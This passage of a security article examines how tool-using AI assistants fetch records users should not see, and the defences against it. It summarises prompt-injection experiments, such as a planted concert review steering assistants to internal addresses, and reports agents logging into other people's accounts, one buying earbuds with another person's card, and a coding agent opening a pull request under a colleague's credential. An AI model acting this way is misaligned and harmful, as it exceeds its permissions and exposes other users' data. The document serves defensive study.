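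The same server ran an administrative interface that could list or delete users. The interface accepted requests only from the server itself, so an outsider couldn't use it directly, but the assistant's tool could because it ran on that server. In the direct scenarios, the attacker asked the assistant in the chat to fetch an internal address. In the indirect one, the attacker put the request in a concert review, which the assistant read when an ordinary user asked about the concert.

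The researchers ran ten trials of each scenario with each model in April 2026. The table shows how many succeeded, excluding port probing.

| Model | List users | Delete a record | Change data, empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
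| GPT-oss 120B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not comply in any scenario. Llama 3.3 complied every time an attacker asked it directly. The models in between were inconsistent. For example, GPT-oss never gave out the user list but carried out the deletion request every time.

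The scoring may explain part of this. A trial of the user-list scenario counted as a success only if the model fetched the address and repeated the data in its reply. A model that fetched the list but didn't repeat it would score zero, even though the back end had accepted the call and the records had entered the context.

The ten trials were also run in one conversation, so each model could see its earlier answers. Claude's refusals became shorter with each repetition, from long explanations to nearly single words. A model that refuses the first request may be more likely to refuse the next nine. Even if the trials had been independent, zero successes in ten would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26% at the 95% confidence level.

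The stricter system prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. It stopped every direct attack on every model. With the planted review, it stopped the attack on GPT-oss but not on Llama, whose count rose from six to ten. The list was text in the prompt, so the model had to apply it. The paper describes the list as catching bad addresses before the model's reasoning can act on them, but that would be true of a check in the application's code.

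Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the stricter prompt amplified the attack on Llama, but they also changed the attack. In the stricter test, the review included extra text claiming that the list of permitted addresses had grown. That text could explain the rise, and so could chance. If the trials were independent and Llama's true rate were the same in both tests, a gap this large would appear about 9% of the time. The rule still failed to protect Llama, which fetched a forbidden address in all ten trials.

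In every scenario the attacker provided the full address, so the experiment measures whether a model will pass on a value the attacker gives it. It doesn't test whether a model would take a number from a document's metadata and use it without being asked.

### Other people's logins, with no attacker

Two other experiments had no attacker. *Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents with a long-term memory, a store of notes from earlier sessions that the application searches for each new task. If many users share the store, a note containing Alice's password, saved during her session, can enter the context while the agent is working for Bob.

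The researchers used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps such as email and shopping with 99 invented users. They put 763 past logins into a shared store. For 84.7% of the apps a task required, the five notes returned by a search of the store included someone else's login. The agents seldom used these logins. In the setup closest to ordinary use, DeepSeek Flash acted in another person's account in none of 60 runs, and in three of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

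They then made the mistake much easier by replacing the user's own login for one app with another user's valid login in 35 tasks. The notes described it as a credential from "my previous sessions" that the agent could use to log in directly. Each of the seven models used the other user's login in 28 to 33 of the 35 runs, and changed something in that user's account in 4 to 15. Without any stored logins, the models looked up the right password, so none of them used the other user's login.

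So and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that used the login was arguably following instructions. The only warning was that the username didn't match the user's name. Agents rarely checked afterwards whose account they were in. After such a login in an earlier set of tasks, DeepSeek Flash looked at the account's profile in 12 of 98 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 5 of 116.

AppWorld's own scoring often didn't catch agents using someone else's login, and 29 such runs passed the official check. One agent passed all nine tests after buying the requested earbuds with another person's saved card and having them sent to that person's address.

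Only the third step differs from an IDOR. Unlike an invoice number, a password proves to the back end that the caller may enter the account, so AppWorld correctly accepted these calls. These results therefore don't directly apply to record numbers.

In another test, closer to the wholesaler's invoices, So and colleagues simulated a shop's customer service. The notes included another customer's record in 86 of 115 tasks. DeepSeek Flash, the only model in this test, opened another customer's data in one task with the notes and in one task without them. The shop's rules require the agent to identify the customer before acting, which may explain the difference from the earlier results. The researchers warn against reading this result as proof that shared memory is safe in that setting.

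Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested coding agents in a more lifelike setting. They cut off 100 real coding sessions from a public collection partway and had a second model continue each one by playing the user and writing the tool results. In the continuation, the user asks the agent to publish code. The agent's own credential fails, and a colleague's working credential is in a nearby file.

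Agents used the colleague's credential in one to six of 100 sessions, depending on the model, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so most often. In one of its sessions, the agent reasoned that switching accounts might be risky, then switched, opened a pull request in the colleague's name, and switched back. When the user objected, the agent used the colleague's account again to close the pull request.

The true rate among agents that saw the credential is probably higher, because Lim and Neo also counted several sessions in which the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it. They made the opportunity subtle to keep the sessions realistic. A human reviewer checked ten sessions and agreed with the automated scoring in all of them.

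Models can also get the requester wrong. *μ-Bench* (2026) tests voice assistants that serve several people in one conversation. The assistant states in each tool call who is asking, and the tool software accepts this without checking the speaker. Depending on which of the four assistants was tested, 21.81% to 71.81% of the conversations with tools included a call that conflicted with what the speaker wanted or was allowed to do. Many of those conversations still ended with the right result. When the scoring also required every call to be authorized, success rates fell by 11 to 24 percentage points.

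A developer of the invoice assistant might add a `customer_id` argument to `get_invoice` so that the back end can compare it with the invoice's owner. If the model fills in that argument, the back end is comparing one value from the model with another.

### Rules and labels

Dong and colleagues found that a rule in the prompt reduced bad calls but did not reliably end them, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found the same. Another study, by So and colleagues, compared such a rule with writing the owner's name beside each login.

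When the agent's instructions included an added sentence telling it to use a stored login only if it belonged to the current user, the number of runs with misuse, out of 35, fell from 31 to 13 for DeepSeek Flash, from 28 to 18 for GPT-5.4 and from 31 to 25 for Claude Sonnet 5. Naming the login's owner had a larger effect, but only in some forms. The first two columns of the table list the login as a record, with or without the owner's name at the end of the line. The last two put it in a sentence about an earlier session.

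| Model | Record, no owner | Record, owner at the end | Sentence, no owner | Sentence naming the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 31 | 23 | 9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31 | 28 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 30 | 28 | 18 | 0 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, which differ only in the name. For three models, the count was already near zero without the name, so adding it could not lower the count much. Adding the name at the end of the line reduced Grok 4.7's count to zero but made almost no difference for Claude Sonnet 5 or gpt-oss-120b.

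The name must also be right. When the researchers wrote the current user's name beside somebody else's login in a sentence, DeepSeek Flash misused the login in 13 of 35 runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19. When the name was in a field at the start of the line, the counts were 32 and 30. A note that names the wrong owner is about as bad as one that names no owner, and an attacker who can write to the store can choose the name.

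The author field in Tom's document assistant may not have the same benefit. The owner of a login is normally the only person who should use it, whereas Marta Olsen wrote the parking note for everyone. A label stating who may open a file would be a closer equivalent, but none of these experiments tests one.

The experiments also give no reason to assume that all of one developer's models are safe. DeepSeek's V4 models obeyed the strictest privacy rule, but its older R1 did most of what TicketOracle's attacker asked. Claude Opus 4.6 refused that attacker every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied personal details in three-quarters of its sessions. The models faced different tasks, and a developer who replaces one model with another would have to repeat the test.

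### How to measure the reuse of document numbers

None of the experiments here measures how often a model takes a document number from a passage's header and sends it, or a number close to it, to a tool. A study could test this with an assistant like Wyke Engineering's, using invented files and the same three tools. The model would see each file's path, author and number in only half of the runs. The questions would be ordinary ones, like Tom's about parking, with no attacker.

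The study would need to separate useful calls from harmful ones. If Tom asks for more detail from the parking note, the model should open document 20417. The questions should therefore include some that can be answered from the passage alone, some that require a second file Tom is allowed to read, and some that can only be answered from a file he is not allowed to read.

For each call, the researchers would then have to work out where the argument came from. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) lists the ways a correct value can reach a call: the model copies it from visible text, takes it from an earlier tool result, uses a default in the tool's schema, reformats a value or infers one. The researchers would add two more categories, numbers the model altered from ones it had seen and numbers it made up.

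Asking another model to do the sorting is risky. In an example from the same paper, four automated judges rejected a correct vehicle number because they couldn't see the earlier tool result it came from. A program could do most of the sorting. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes a procedure that looks for an exact match in what the user typed, then for one in earlier tool results, then for a recognisable transformation of a known value. It uses a model only when these checks fail and the argument doesn't carry authority. Because the program checks the user's text first, the test questions must not contain document numbers, or it would attribute to Tom a value that the model had copied from the header.

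The researchers could find out whether the header was the source by changing 20417 there to another number, leaving everything else alone and checking whether the model's calls changed to match. They would need to run each version several times, because the test with incomes showed how much identical runs can differ.

Altered numbers also need a baseline. If the files had random eight-digit numbers, a made-up number would fall within ten of a given file's number only about once in five million tries, so even a few such calls would show that the model was counting up or down from a number it had seen. But a model might be less likely to do this when the numbers look random, so a second set of files should have consecutive numbers.

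Like So and colleagues, the study should separately report how often the model saw a number, how often it used one in a call, and how often it received or displayed a forbidden file. It should run against both a back end that refuses forbidden files and one that doesn't, because a model may try the next number after a refusal.

It would also need far more runs than most of these experiments had. If a model makes no harmful call in n independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. A hundred clean runs therefore rule out only rates above about 3%. In a company whose staff ask 2,000 questions a day, a 3% rate would mean 60 harmful calls daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean runs for each combination of model and prompt.

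## Checking every call against the user's rights

How often a model requests a forbidden document matters much less if the back end refuses every such request. Suppose Tom's assistant requests document 20416, the price sheet, which Tom isn't allowed to read. The model may have copied the number from a passage, counted down from 20417 or followed a planted instruction, and it may do this once in a thousand sessions or in all of them. If the back end checks Tom's rights on every call, he doesn't get the file in any of these cases.

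### Why an identifier can't work as a password

Unlike a password, which only one person should know, an identifier appears in receipts, links, emails and log files, so many people may know it, including some who may not be entitled to the record. It also stays the same when their rights change. If Marta moves off the Kestrel project, the company can withdraw her access to the price sheet, but she still knows its number.

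On this view, hiding identifiers or making them random doesn't fix the real fault. OWASP's rule that every function taking an identifier should check access supports this. The summary in *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* adds that developers should use IDs stored in the session, not those the client sends. The advice isn't new, since the flaw also topped OWASP's 2019 list, according to ADTmag's *API Security Project Identifies Top 10 Vulnerabilities* (2019). Prynn describes some applications that give access to a record to anyone who knows its UUID, without checking how the user is related to the record.

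For language-model applications, OWASP recommends checking every request, a rule it calls complete mediation. It also recommends running each action with the user's own rights and the fewest privileges needed. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* likewise tells app developers that the services behind a model's functions need their own authentication and authorization.

The argument's main strength is that one rule covers every way a wrong number can arise, so the developer doesn't have to predict how the model will behave or find out afterwards why it chose a value.

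### The same look-up with and without the check

Wyke Engineering's `open_document` tool might run this database query, in which `:number` stands for the value in the model's call:

```
SELECT path, body
FROM   documents
WHERE  number = :number
```

The query returns any document that exists. To add the check, the developer needs a second table, here called `readers`, with one row for each person who may read each document:

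```
SELECT d.path, d.body
FROM   documents AS d
JOIN   readers   AS r ON r.document = d.number
WHERE  d.number = :number
AND    r.person = :person
```

In `readers`, document 20417 has rows for Marta and Tom, while 20416 has a row only for Marta. When Tom's assistant requests 20416, the database finds the document and Marta's row, but the last line of the query excludes that row because the person isn't Tom. The query returns nothing, as it would for a number that doesn't exist.

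The check depends on where `:person` comes from. The application should fill it in from Tom's login session:

```
def open_document(number, session):
    return database.fetch(QUERY,
                          number=number,
                          person=session["user_id"])
```

The model supplies `number`. The tool declaration has no argument for a person, so the model can't name Marta in the call. If there were such an argument, a prompt that claimed to come from Marta could defeat the check.

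The assistant's other two tools need the same condition. With it, `search_by_owner` returns only one of Marta's three documents to Tom. `list_folder` shows him the parking note but not the attendee list, and it should leave out the Bids folder because he can't read anything in it. The model still supplies the owner's name, but the name can now only narrow the set of documents Tom is already allowed to read. In the document manager Metula described, the owner value determined the whole set.

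Developers can easily forget a condition they have to add to every query. GitHub's *Insecure Direct Object Reference* explains that its code usually looks up objects through their association with the current user or organisation, so the lookup itself limits the search to what that user or organisation has. GitHub notes that this reduces accidental IDOR if developers use it consistently, since they can still fetch an object directly by its database ID. Some databases can also attach the condition to the table itself, which PostgreSQL calls row-level security. The application still has to tell the database who the user is, and administrator accounts bypass the rule.

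### Two endpoints in Quarkslab's medical assistant

Quarkslab's medical assistant has a vulnerable and a protected version of the same chat, and its web page can send messages to either one, at `/api/chat` or `/api/chat-secure`. The tools in both versions use the same helper function to fetch a record, but the protected version first compares the requested number with the logged-in patient's.

Quarkslab then tried the malicious web page on the repaired tool, using the original system prompt. That prompt had no rule about other patients' records and had earlier failed to stop a plain question. This time the assistant did not get the record. This is good evidence that the code change blocked the attack, because the original prompt was the weaker of the two prompts.

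The tool's schema declares the patient number as text, while the session may hold it as a whole number. In Python, the text "1" and the number 1 are not equal, so comparing them directly would deny John Doe access to his own record. This mistake would not expose the record to another patient.

Quarkslab's rule is also about as simple as an access rule can be, because each patient may see exactly one record. An assistant for doctors would need something like the `readers` table, with a row for each patient in a doctor's care.

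### The user's credentials or a service account

Wyke's tools reach the document store through a service account, so the application's code adds Tom's rights to the query above.

The alternative is to pass on Tom's own credentials. He signs in to the document store and approves the assistant's access, and the store issues a token that represents him. The application attaches the token to each call, and the store applies the same rules as if he had opened the file himself. For a tool that reads a user's code repository, OWASP recommends this kind of sign-in through OAuth, with only the permissions the tool needs.

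| | Service account | User's own credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Whose rights the store checks | The application's | Tom's |
| What must check Tom's rights | Every tool's code | The store |
| Result if one tool omits the check | Tom can get any file | The store still refuses |
| Users without an account in the store | Can use the assistant | Can't use it |
| Scheduled jobs with no user present | Work | Usually need another login |

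Passing on the user's credentials is the better choice where staff already have accounts with separate permissions, as they do in most document systems. It helps little when the back-end system has no access rules of its own. A shop's order database, for example, rarely has a login for each customer, so the shop's chatbot will probably need a service account and a permission check in the code.

Even a server that holds a user's own token can use it for someone else's calls. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai et al., 2026) describes three ways that MCP servers handle authorization. Some never check it. Many check once, then store the result and reuse it for later calls. A smaller number tie the authorization to the caller and request it again when the caller changes.

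Under the second arrangement, Marta might sign in to a shared server, which stores her token. Tom's assistant then calls the same server and requests 20416. The server sends Marta's token to the document store, which correctly returns the price sheet because the token is valid and carries her rights. Huang and colleagues call this caller identity confusion. They blame the way developers write the servers, not the MCP specification, which doesn't specify how to limit stored authorization to one caller.

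### What agent frameworks check by default

A developer might expect the framework between the model and the tools to do some of this checking. Mellafe Zuvic tested this in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) by reading the public source code of LlamaIndex, LangChain and its companion LangGraph, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

Mellafe Zuvic separates two kinds of control. Capability gating limits which tools an agent has. Per-call authorization checks whether a particular call, with its particular values, is allowed for this user in this session. All the audited software had capability gating by default, but none had per-call authorization.

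- LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name in the model's output, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but their return values don't reliably stop it. Developers can also add a human approval step, which is off by default.
- LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. If no such tool exists, the model gets an error message, and the framework doesn't treat the attempt as a security event.
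- The Stripe toolkit has a fixed list of permitted actions, and a Stripe key can restrict them further. Within those limits, it forwards the model's values for the amount, the customer and the payment.

To confirm this, Mellafe Zuvic built a LangChain tool that changes a merchant's payout account and connected it to a mock back end. Fixed text naming an attacker's account stood in for a manipulated model's output. LangChain ran the call, and the payout account changed. A companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result.

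The audit covers only what happens between the model and the tool. If the tool runs a query limited to Tom's documents, the default dispatch does no harm. Mellafe Zuvic therefore uses the label "confused deputy" only where a developer treats the model's well-formed arguments as permission, and describes the findings as documented design choices, not as vulnerabilities in the frameworks. LangChain has no way to determine who owns invoice 48214, but it could require developers to supply a function that checks this, and block every call until they do.

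The audit covers specific versions of the code, such as LlamaIndex 0.14.23, so its findings may not hold for later ones. A test from October suggests that LangGraph, at least, still ran any well-formed call it received. Divya (2026) reports in *Researchers Discover 253 Security Vulnerabilities Across 343 AI Agent Tools* that researchers had models repeat an attacker's text containing a tool name and arguments, and six frameworks, including LangGraph, executed it as a call. The test examined how frameworks recognise calls, not whose records they return. Developers can check their own version by signing in as one test user, requesting another's record and seeing whether the function runs.

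### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools and allows or denies each call. It uses no language model. Its rules come from a policy that the operator writes and that nothing the model produces can change. It applies five stages in order:

1. Scope. ScopeGate denies a call to any tool that the policy doesn't list, including a misspelled one.
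2. Authorization. Some arguments have a list of permitted values, such as the merchant's verified account. ScopeGate denies a call with any other value.
3. Money ceiling. For payments and refunds, the amount must be an ordinary number between zero and a set maximum.
4. Idempotency. An idempotency key is a unique label that prevents a repeated request from causing a second payment. If a tool needs one and the application hasn't supplied it, ScopeGate denies the call.
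5. Default deny. Only a call that passes every stage goes through, and any error in the process counts as a denial.

An early prototype failed at the third stage. It denied amounts greater than the maximum, but the special value NaN ("not a number") isn't greater than anything, so the prototype let it through. The current version allows an amount only if it is finite and 0 ≤ amount ≤ maximum, which excludes NaN. Other access checks also benefit from listing the conditions for allowing a call and denying everything else.

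Mellafe Zuvic reports four sets of results:

| Test | Calls that should fail | Denied | Legitimate calls | Wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared bypass attempts | 48 | 48 | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 as attacker, 40 rounds | 29 | 29 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary payment requests | – | – | 10 | 0 |
| Latam-GPT as a payment agent | 10 | 10 | – | – |

In the second test, the attacking model received the reason for each denial and could adjust its next attempt. Nine of its 40 rounds produced malformed calls. Even if the 29 unauthorized attempts were independent, the true bypass rate could be as high as about 10% at the 95% confidence level. The ten denials in the last row provide little more evidence than one would, because ScopeGate always returns the same result for the same forbidden account.

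The evidence on wrongly denied calls is the thinnest. None of the ten ordinary requests was wrongly denied, but the true rate could still be as high as 26%, and companies will switch off a control that often blocks honest users. Mellafe Zuvic also wrote the software, the policy and the 48 bypass attempts, so an independent test would add a lot.

Mellafe Zuvic's separate measurements support keeping this decision away from the model. The tests presented the attacker's instruction to 27 models as a step the user's task required. The 12 cheaper models attempted the forbidden action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. A company is more likely to choose a cheaper model for a busy customer chatbot.

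ScopeGate suits payments better than document look-ups. A merchant may have one verified account, but Tom may be allowed to read thousands of documents. The published procedure attaches each list of permitted values to a tool, not to a user, so the application would have to load a separate policy for each session. The policy must also stay fixed during a conversation, so Tom would be refused a document shared with him halfway through and could still open one he had just lost the right to read. A query on `readers` instead uses the permissions in force when it runs.

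In its second stage, ScopeGate denies tools that the policy doesn't mention, but it checks only arguments that have a list. If the operator permits `get_invoice` and forgets to restrict `invoice_id`, any invoice number passes.

### How often MCP servers lack these checks

Several surveys from 2026 looked for missing security checks in MCP servers. Akamai reviewed the authentication, authorization and back-end commands of about 300 official servers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues searched the internet for live servers and recorded how each one handled logins (*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*). *Exposed by Design* did the same for a smaller group. Huang and colleagues analysed servers' code and ran some of their tools. *ToFu* tested whether tools respect the limits in their own descriptions.

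| Survey | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Akamai | About 300 official servers | Three vulnerable projects described, no overall rate |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | 40.55% without authentication |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 internet-facing servers | 91.8% without OAuth |
| Huang and colleagues | 6,137 servers | 46.4% with missing, stored or reused authorization |
| *ToFu* | 3,405 tools from 273 repositories | 253 confirmed bugs in 118 servers |

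None of these figures measures the share of servers that would give a signed-in user someone else's record. Huang and colleagues come closest, because they ask whether each call is authorized for the caller who made it, but they don't ask whether the caller owns the record. A server without authentication can't check ownership because it doesn't know who is calling. Many such servers may have nothing to protect. In a random sample of them, Zhou and colleagues found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data.

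One, however, belonged to a customer-management system that its owner had meant to keep internal. Anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

The results of the two internet surveys are closer than they first appear, because one reported the share of servers without any authentication (40.55%) and the other reported the share without OAuth (91.8%). In the first survey, which had the larger sample, 69.55% of servers lacked OAuth. The remaining difference may come from how the researchers chose the servers. Servers that use OAuth can also have flaws. Zhou and colleagues could fully test 119 of them and found at least one flaw in every server's login process.

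In one of Akamai's cases, the server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data, did much of what OWASP recommends. It verified the user's token, assigned a clearance level from "Public" to "Secret" and inspected the query before running it. But it placed another argument, the database name, at the front of the same command without inspecting it, so an attacker could put commands there and get around the clearance levels. Apache released a fix in December 2025. A server for another database, Apache Pinot, checked only that each query began with the word "SELECT", as any request to read data does, and it ran without authentication when reached over the web.

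In both cases, the server lets a model write the query. `get_invoice` accepts one number, so the developer can check who owns that one invoice. With a free-form query, the check has to cover every table and row the query could touch, so the database's own permissions should enforce it.

### What the check can't stop

The check approves any call that the user has a right to make, whoever caused it. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent read only files that its user could read. If a planted note led Marta's assistant to open the price sheet and email it to a stranger, the document store would treat the request as a legitimate one from Marta.

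One way to narrow this gap is to limit each session to the tools the user's task needs. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), a model reads the user's request and the list of available tools before the session starts and lists the ones the task requires. The system blocks the rest. If Marta asks only where visitors should park, the email tool would probably not be on the list. The model that writes the list never receives retrieved documents or tool results, so a planted note can't influence its choices.

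This conflicts with Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no part of a policy may come from a model. The rule seems too strict for Marta, whose own request is trustworthy, but right for a public chatbot, where the person typing may be the attacker. The method also can't replace the check on records, because it restricts an argument only when the user's request determines the value. If Tom asks for "the latest note on the Leeds visit", the agent has to look up the document number itself, and the method would allow any number.

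The check also requires knowing who the user is. Yuma AI's chatbot and the shop chatbot that Shah tested answered people who hadn't signed in. A shop can send a one-time code to the email address on the order and have its server, not the model, verify the code the person enters. The server can then record in the session which orders that person may see.

Permissions can be wrong as well. If someone in HR mistakenly shares a folder of reviews with the whole company, the check will let Tom's assistant read it. He might never have found the folder by browsing, but an assistant that searches every file he is allowed to open could show him the reviews in answer to an ordinary question.

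The hardest part is getting every service behind the assistant to apply the check. If each of 200 functions independently had a 99% chance of including it, the chance that all of them did would be about 13%. Old internal services are likely to do worse, because their developers often assumed that only trusted colleagues or other programs would call them. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes how large companies have connected such services to assistants. A team could set up an MCP server in an afternoon. Some monitoring servers had no authentication because they were "internal only", and others used one key for all callers, so they couldn't identify which employee was calling. When an employee left, the company had to contact each server's team to remove their access.

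NetrunSecurity's prevention list, copied from OWASP, includes writing authorization tests and not releasing changes that fail them. For an old service, a tester could sign in as two invented employees, call every function as one with the other's identifiers, and check that the service refuses each call. The tests should include functions that list or search records.

Where nobody can safely change the old code, a company can put a gateway in front of it that requires a login and records each call. ScopeGate can run there, though Mellafe Zuvic tested it only inside an application, and it protects only calls that pass through it. A gateway can easily block Tom from the payroll service entirely. To let him open document 20417 but not 20416, it needs the list of who may read each document, which may exist only in the old code.

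## Keeping real identifiers out of the model's context

While an old service still lacks an access check, a developer can limit which values reach that service. The model can't count down from 20417 if it never reads that number, and a tool that doesn't accept document numbers can't forward 20416 to the document store. Limiting these values helps even where the check exists, because replies then disclose fewer identifiers.

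### Arguments that the server fills in

When Priya asks for her unpaid invoices, the tool needs to identify the customer she works for. The application already has this information from her login, so the model doesn't need to supply it.

Microsoft (2024) gives an example of what can happen when the model supplies a user ID. A user asks for their grocery transactions and says their user ID is 456, and the model may use that number instead of the one the application gave it. The harm depends on whether the back-end services check the logged-in user's rights.

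In LangChain, a developer can keep the value away from the model by adding a parameter called `runtime` to a tool. As LangChain's *Tools* explains, the framework leaves this parameter out of the schema it sends to the model and fills it in when the tool runs. The application passes in the user's ID at the start of each run, and the tool reads it from there:

```
def get_account_info(runtime):
    user_id = runtime.context.user_id
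    ...
```

When a user asks for their balance, the model makes a call with no arguments, so it can't name another account. Developers can also mark an individual argument so that the model doesn't supply it, according to LangChain's *InjectedToolArg*.

Using `runtime` doesn't hide a tool's other arguments from the model. In another example on the same LangChain page, the `get_user_info` tool has the hidden `runtime` parameter and an ordinary `user_id` that the model fills in. In the sample conversation, one session saves a person's name, age and email address under the ID abc123, and a second session gets them back by asking for that ID. This is harmless as a demonstration of long-term memory, but in a customer chatbot the same code would give anyone's details to whoever typed the right ID. `save_user_info` would also let them overwrite those details.

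OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has a similar mechanism. The developer puts data such as the user's name and ID in an object and passes it to the agent run. Tools can read the object, but OpenAI's *Context management* states that the SDK does not send it to the model. OpenAI's *Context Management* for the JavaScript version describes the same behavior.

Values from the object can still reach the model if the developer's code puts them in the context. The tool in OpenAI's Python example returns a sentence that includes the user's name, and that sentence becomes part of the conversation. OpenAI also suggests using the object to write the system prompt, for instance to include that name. A developer who included the ID as well would put it in the context.

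The server can fill in an argument when the session determines its value, as with the patient number in Quarkslab's repaired assistant. Harrow Foods has many invoices, though, so the server can fill in the customer but not the invoice Priya means.

### Session handles

A session handle is a short label that the server translates into a record's real identifier, using a table kept for one conversation. The model can therefore choose between records without their real identifiers appearing in its context.

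Web developers used this method long before language models. OWASP's *Top 10 2013 A4* (2013) describes a drop-down list of six items that the current user may access. The page labels them 1 to 6, and the server maps the chosen number back to the database key.

OWASP's ESAPI, a library of security functions, called such a table an access reference map. According to OWASP's *AccessReferenceMap*, the program loads the map with real objects, such as files, and keeps it in the user's session. The map gives each object an indirect reference. When a reference comes back, the map returns the matching object, or raises an access-control error if there is none. *RandomAccessReferenceMap* (Williams and Schmidt, 2007) is a version whose references are random six-character strings, which are harder to guess than small integers.

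Here is how Wyke Engineering's assistant could use the method. Tom asks about parking at the company's sites, and the search returns passages from three files he may read. The server issues three handles:

| Handle | Document number | Path |
|---|---|---|
| doc-1 | 20417 | Projects/Kestrel/Visits/parking.docx |
| doc-2 | 19862 | Sites/Hull/parking.docx |
| doc-3 | 20455 | Sites/Leeds/access.docx |

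The table stays on the server. The model reads the three passages, each under its handle. `open_document` now takes a handle instead of a number:

```
def open_document(handle, session):
    number = session["handles"].get(handle)
    if number is None:
        return "No such document in this conversation."
    return database.fetch(QUERY,
                          number=number,
                          person=session["user_id"])
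```

A call for doc-2 opens document 19862. A call for doc-4 fails because the table has no such entry, and the function returns before it queries the database. A call for 20416 fails the same way, even though that document exists, because 20416 isn't a handle.

The server has to look handles up in a table, not calculate them. If the developer made handles by subtracting a fixed amount from the document number, every document would have a handle, and the model could count through them as before.

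This code uses the query that checks `readers`, so the server still compares Tom's rights with the document. OWASP's 2013 advice might suggest that this check is unnecessary. It introduces its measures with the phrase "selecting an approach" for each object, and lists handles first and access checks second. Montana State University's *Insecure Direct Object References* reproduces the full text, which applies access checks to direct references from an untrusted source. A server that uses handles no longer accepts those references.

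But handles limit access only if the search that creates them returns just the documents the user may open. If the search runs under a service account and doesn't filter results by the user's rights, doc-2 could stand for the price sheet, and Tom could open it. Rights can also change after the server issues a handle. If Marta loses access to the Kestrel files during a conversation, her handles for them could keep working until it ends.

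### What handles leave open

Handles replace the identifiers that the application adds, but not those in the documents themselves. If the parking note mentions document 20416, the number still enters the context. `open_document` would reject it, but any other tool that takes document numbers would accept it.

Names are harder to contain because many tools need to accept free text. The developer could replace Marta's name above the passage with person-1 and make `search_by_owner` accept only that handle. But then Tom couldn't do an ordinary search for a colleague whose name he knows. If the tool accepts names, it still has to filter the results by Tom's access rights. A search for "Kestrel prices" needs the same filter.

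Handles also don't protect records that the user is entitled to read. In the GitHub demonstration, even if a server had called the private repositories repo-1 to repo-12, the agent could still have read them and published what it found.

A handle should also work only in the conversation that received it. If a developer keeps one table for the whole application, anyone who sees a handle in a forwarded reply can use it to open the document. Someone could also guess a valid handle. Six characters drawn from 26 letters and ten digits give about 2.2 billion strings, so if the shared table held a million live entries, about one guess in 2,200 would find one. With a separate table for each session, a guess can at most find something the session already has.

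Short handles create a different problem when they outlast the conversation. Suppose the assistant saves a note that the Hull parking rules are in doc-2, then reads the note in a session the next week. By then, doc-2 may stand for another document, so the assistant would open the wrong file without getting an error. Random handles avoid this because an old one would fail.

### Planning with variables

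With handles, the model still reads the documents. Another design hides the contents as well.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model has the tools and takes its instructions from the user. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. In Willison's example, the user asks for a summary of their latest email:

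1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The controller does so without showing the privileged model the text.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

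This design is meant to keep malicious instructions away from the model that can act on them, and it hides identifiers as a side effect. If a variable holds a document's number, the privileged model can pass the variable to `open_document` without seeing the number, so it can't change 20417 to 20416.

This also means the privileged model can't detect a wrong value. If the quarantined model is used to find the relevant document number in an email, a planted sentence could make it return 20416, which the privileged model would pass on without reading it. Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text through would also undo the protection.

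*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names CaMeL and FIDES as systems that implement the pattern. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, converts the user's request into steps in a language like Python. According to Willison, it then checks the inputs and outputs of each step so that data passes only to the right places. For example, a user might ask it to "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting", and the meeting notes might contain an instruction to send something else. Willison has since added a note to the 2023 post saying that CaMeL addresses a flaw in the original proposal.

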